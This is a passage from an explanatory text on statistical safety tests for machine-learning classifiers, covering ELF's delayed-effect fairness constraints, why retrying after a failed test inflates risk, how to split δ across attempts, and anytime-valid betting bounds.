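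The researchers tested ELF on records of young people leaving foster care in the United States. The classifiers predicted whether each person would have a full-time job, and the constraints required that the later effects on Black and on White youth be no worse than under the old classifier. Each constraint had a δ of 10%. In 500 trials at each sample size, ELF never returned a classifier that violated either constraint. None of the competing algorithms ever satisfied both constraints. Three of those algorithms enforce ordinary fairness definitions, and one of the three is quasi-Seldonian.

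To be safe, ELF gave up some accuracy and sometimes returned no solution. With 1,000 training records, its classifiers were 83% accurate, compared with more than 90% for the competitors, though this gap shrank with more data. ELF returned a solution in 91% of trials with 4,096 records and in none with fewer than 1,000.

The experiment says less about real delayed effects than its setting suggests, because the researchers generated the effects from a formula. In the main version, a person's later outcome was

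0.9 × prediction + 0.1 × random noise,

with a different average noise for each race. The average outcome for a group therefore depended on the classifier only through how often it predicted a job. The constraints amounted to a requirement to predict employment at least as often as the old classifier did, and the competing algorithms had never received that requirement. The result confirms that ELF can enforce this constraint from recorded outcomes. It does not show how often ordinary fairness constraints cause delayed harm in practice.

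Measuring later effects also requires older data. If the outcome is savings after two years, even the newest usable records describe decisions made two years ago. Weber and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the world has not changed since then, and warn that changes can build up over such a long wait. A user may have to either accept outdated data or measure a more immediate effect that isn't the harm they want to prevent.

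### Retrying after No Solution Found

An NSF is disappointing, and the natural response is to try again. Suppose a hospital trains a new classifier after each NSF and tests it on new data, always with δ at 5%. If every candidate's miss rate is just above the tolerance, each has about a 5% chance of passing. The probability that at least one passes in ten independent attempts is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

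Each run of the algorithm satisfies its guarantee, but the hospital will use the first classifier that passes, so the chance that it ends up with an unacceptable one is 40%.

If the hospital reuses the same test data, the probability that an unacceptable candidate passes depends on what the hospital learns from each failure. Suppose the test data affects its next choice only by showing that the last candidate failed. Because the hospital stops at the first pass, it chooses a new candidate only when all the earlier ones have failed. The sequence of candidates it would try is therefore the same for every possible set of test data. By the union bound, the probability that an unacceptable one passes in ten attempts is at most 10 × 5%, or 50%.

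There is no such limit if the developers look at the tumours the classifier missed and correct those errors. In the extreme case, the classifier could memorize all 1,000 test tumours, pass with no misses, and still miss most tumours in new patients.

The remedy is to share δ among the attempts, as for a fixed list of candidates. A hospital that plans at most ten attempts can give each a failure probability of 0.5%. With 1,000 tumours and the exact binomial bound, a classifier could then miss at most 32 tumours and pass, instead of 38. If the hospital doesn't know how many attempts it will need, it can give attempt number k a failure probability of

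δ / (k(k + 1)).

These shares never add up to more than δ, however long the series continues.

| Attempt | Ten equal shares of 5% | Shares for any number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.83% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.42% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.045% |

The second scheme makes early attempts easier to pass and late ones much harder. Both schemes work with new data for each attempt, and also with the same data if the developers learn only whether each candidate failed. They do not help if the developers study the test data between attempts.

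Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that each safety test should use data that no earlier test has used, but SPIN reuses its test data because new data alone would give much wider bounds. They argue that the resulting error can be negligible compared with the error from ignoring change over time. The violation rates support this comparison, though reuse may partly explain why SPIN's rate exceeded 5%.

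### Bounds that stay valid at any stopping time

The hospital could keep the rejected classifier and collect more data instead of training a new one, but with an ordinary bound this is another form of retrying. If the hospital recomputed a 95% bound after every new tumour and stopped as soon as the bound fell below the tolerance, a classifier with a miss rate very slightly above 5% would almost certainly pass eventually, because a long enough run of good results would occur by chance.

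An anytime-valid bound is a series of upper bounds on the risk, one for each sample size. With probability at least 1 − δ, none of them is ever below the true risk, so the user can check the bound as data arrive and stop at any time without losing the guarantee.

The simplest way to construct one is to treat each look as a separate attempt and divide δ among them as above. If the hospital looks after every tumour, look 1,000 gets a tiny share, so Hoeffding's margin at that point is 9.2 percentage points instead of 3.9. This margin is wider than necessary because consecutive looks use almost the same data, so their bounds tend to fail together.

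The betting method makes better use of the data, because its $20 target is valid whenever testing stops. Suppose the gambler places the same bets as in the earlier tumour example, and the classifier misses 31 of the first 1,000 tumours. The gambler has just under $6, so the classifier fails for now. The hospital tests it on 200 more tumours, and it misses 4. The gambler's money grows to more than $60, so the classifier passes without any adjustment to δ.

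The gambler cannot carry this money over to a different classifier, because it is evidence only about the one that made those 35 misses. A replacement needs its own game and its own share of δ. The classifier must also stay the same between batches, so the hospital cannot retrain it on the first 1,000 tumours and then continue the same game.

### Corrupted data

Finally, the records have to be genuine. A classifier that misses 45 of 1,000 tumours fails the exact binomial test at a tolerance of 5%, but it would pass if someone added 200 invented records of detected tumours. In a 2020 security analysis, Ozisik and Thomas found that such safety tests are vulnerable to corrupted data, and they proposed defences.
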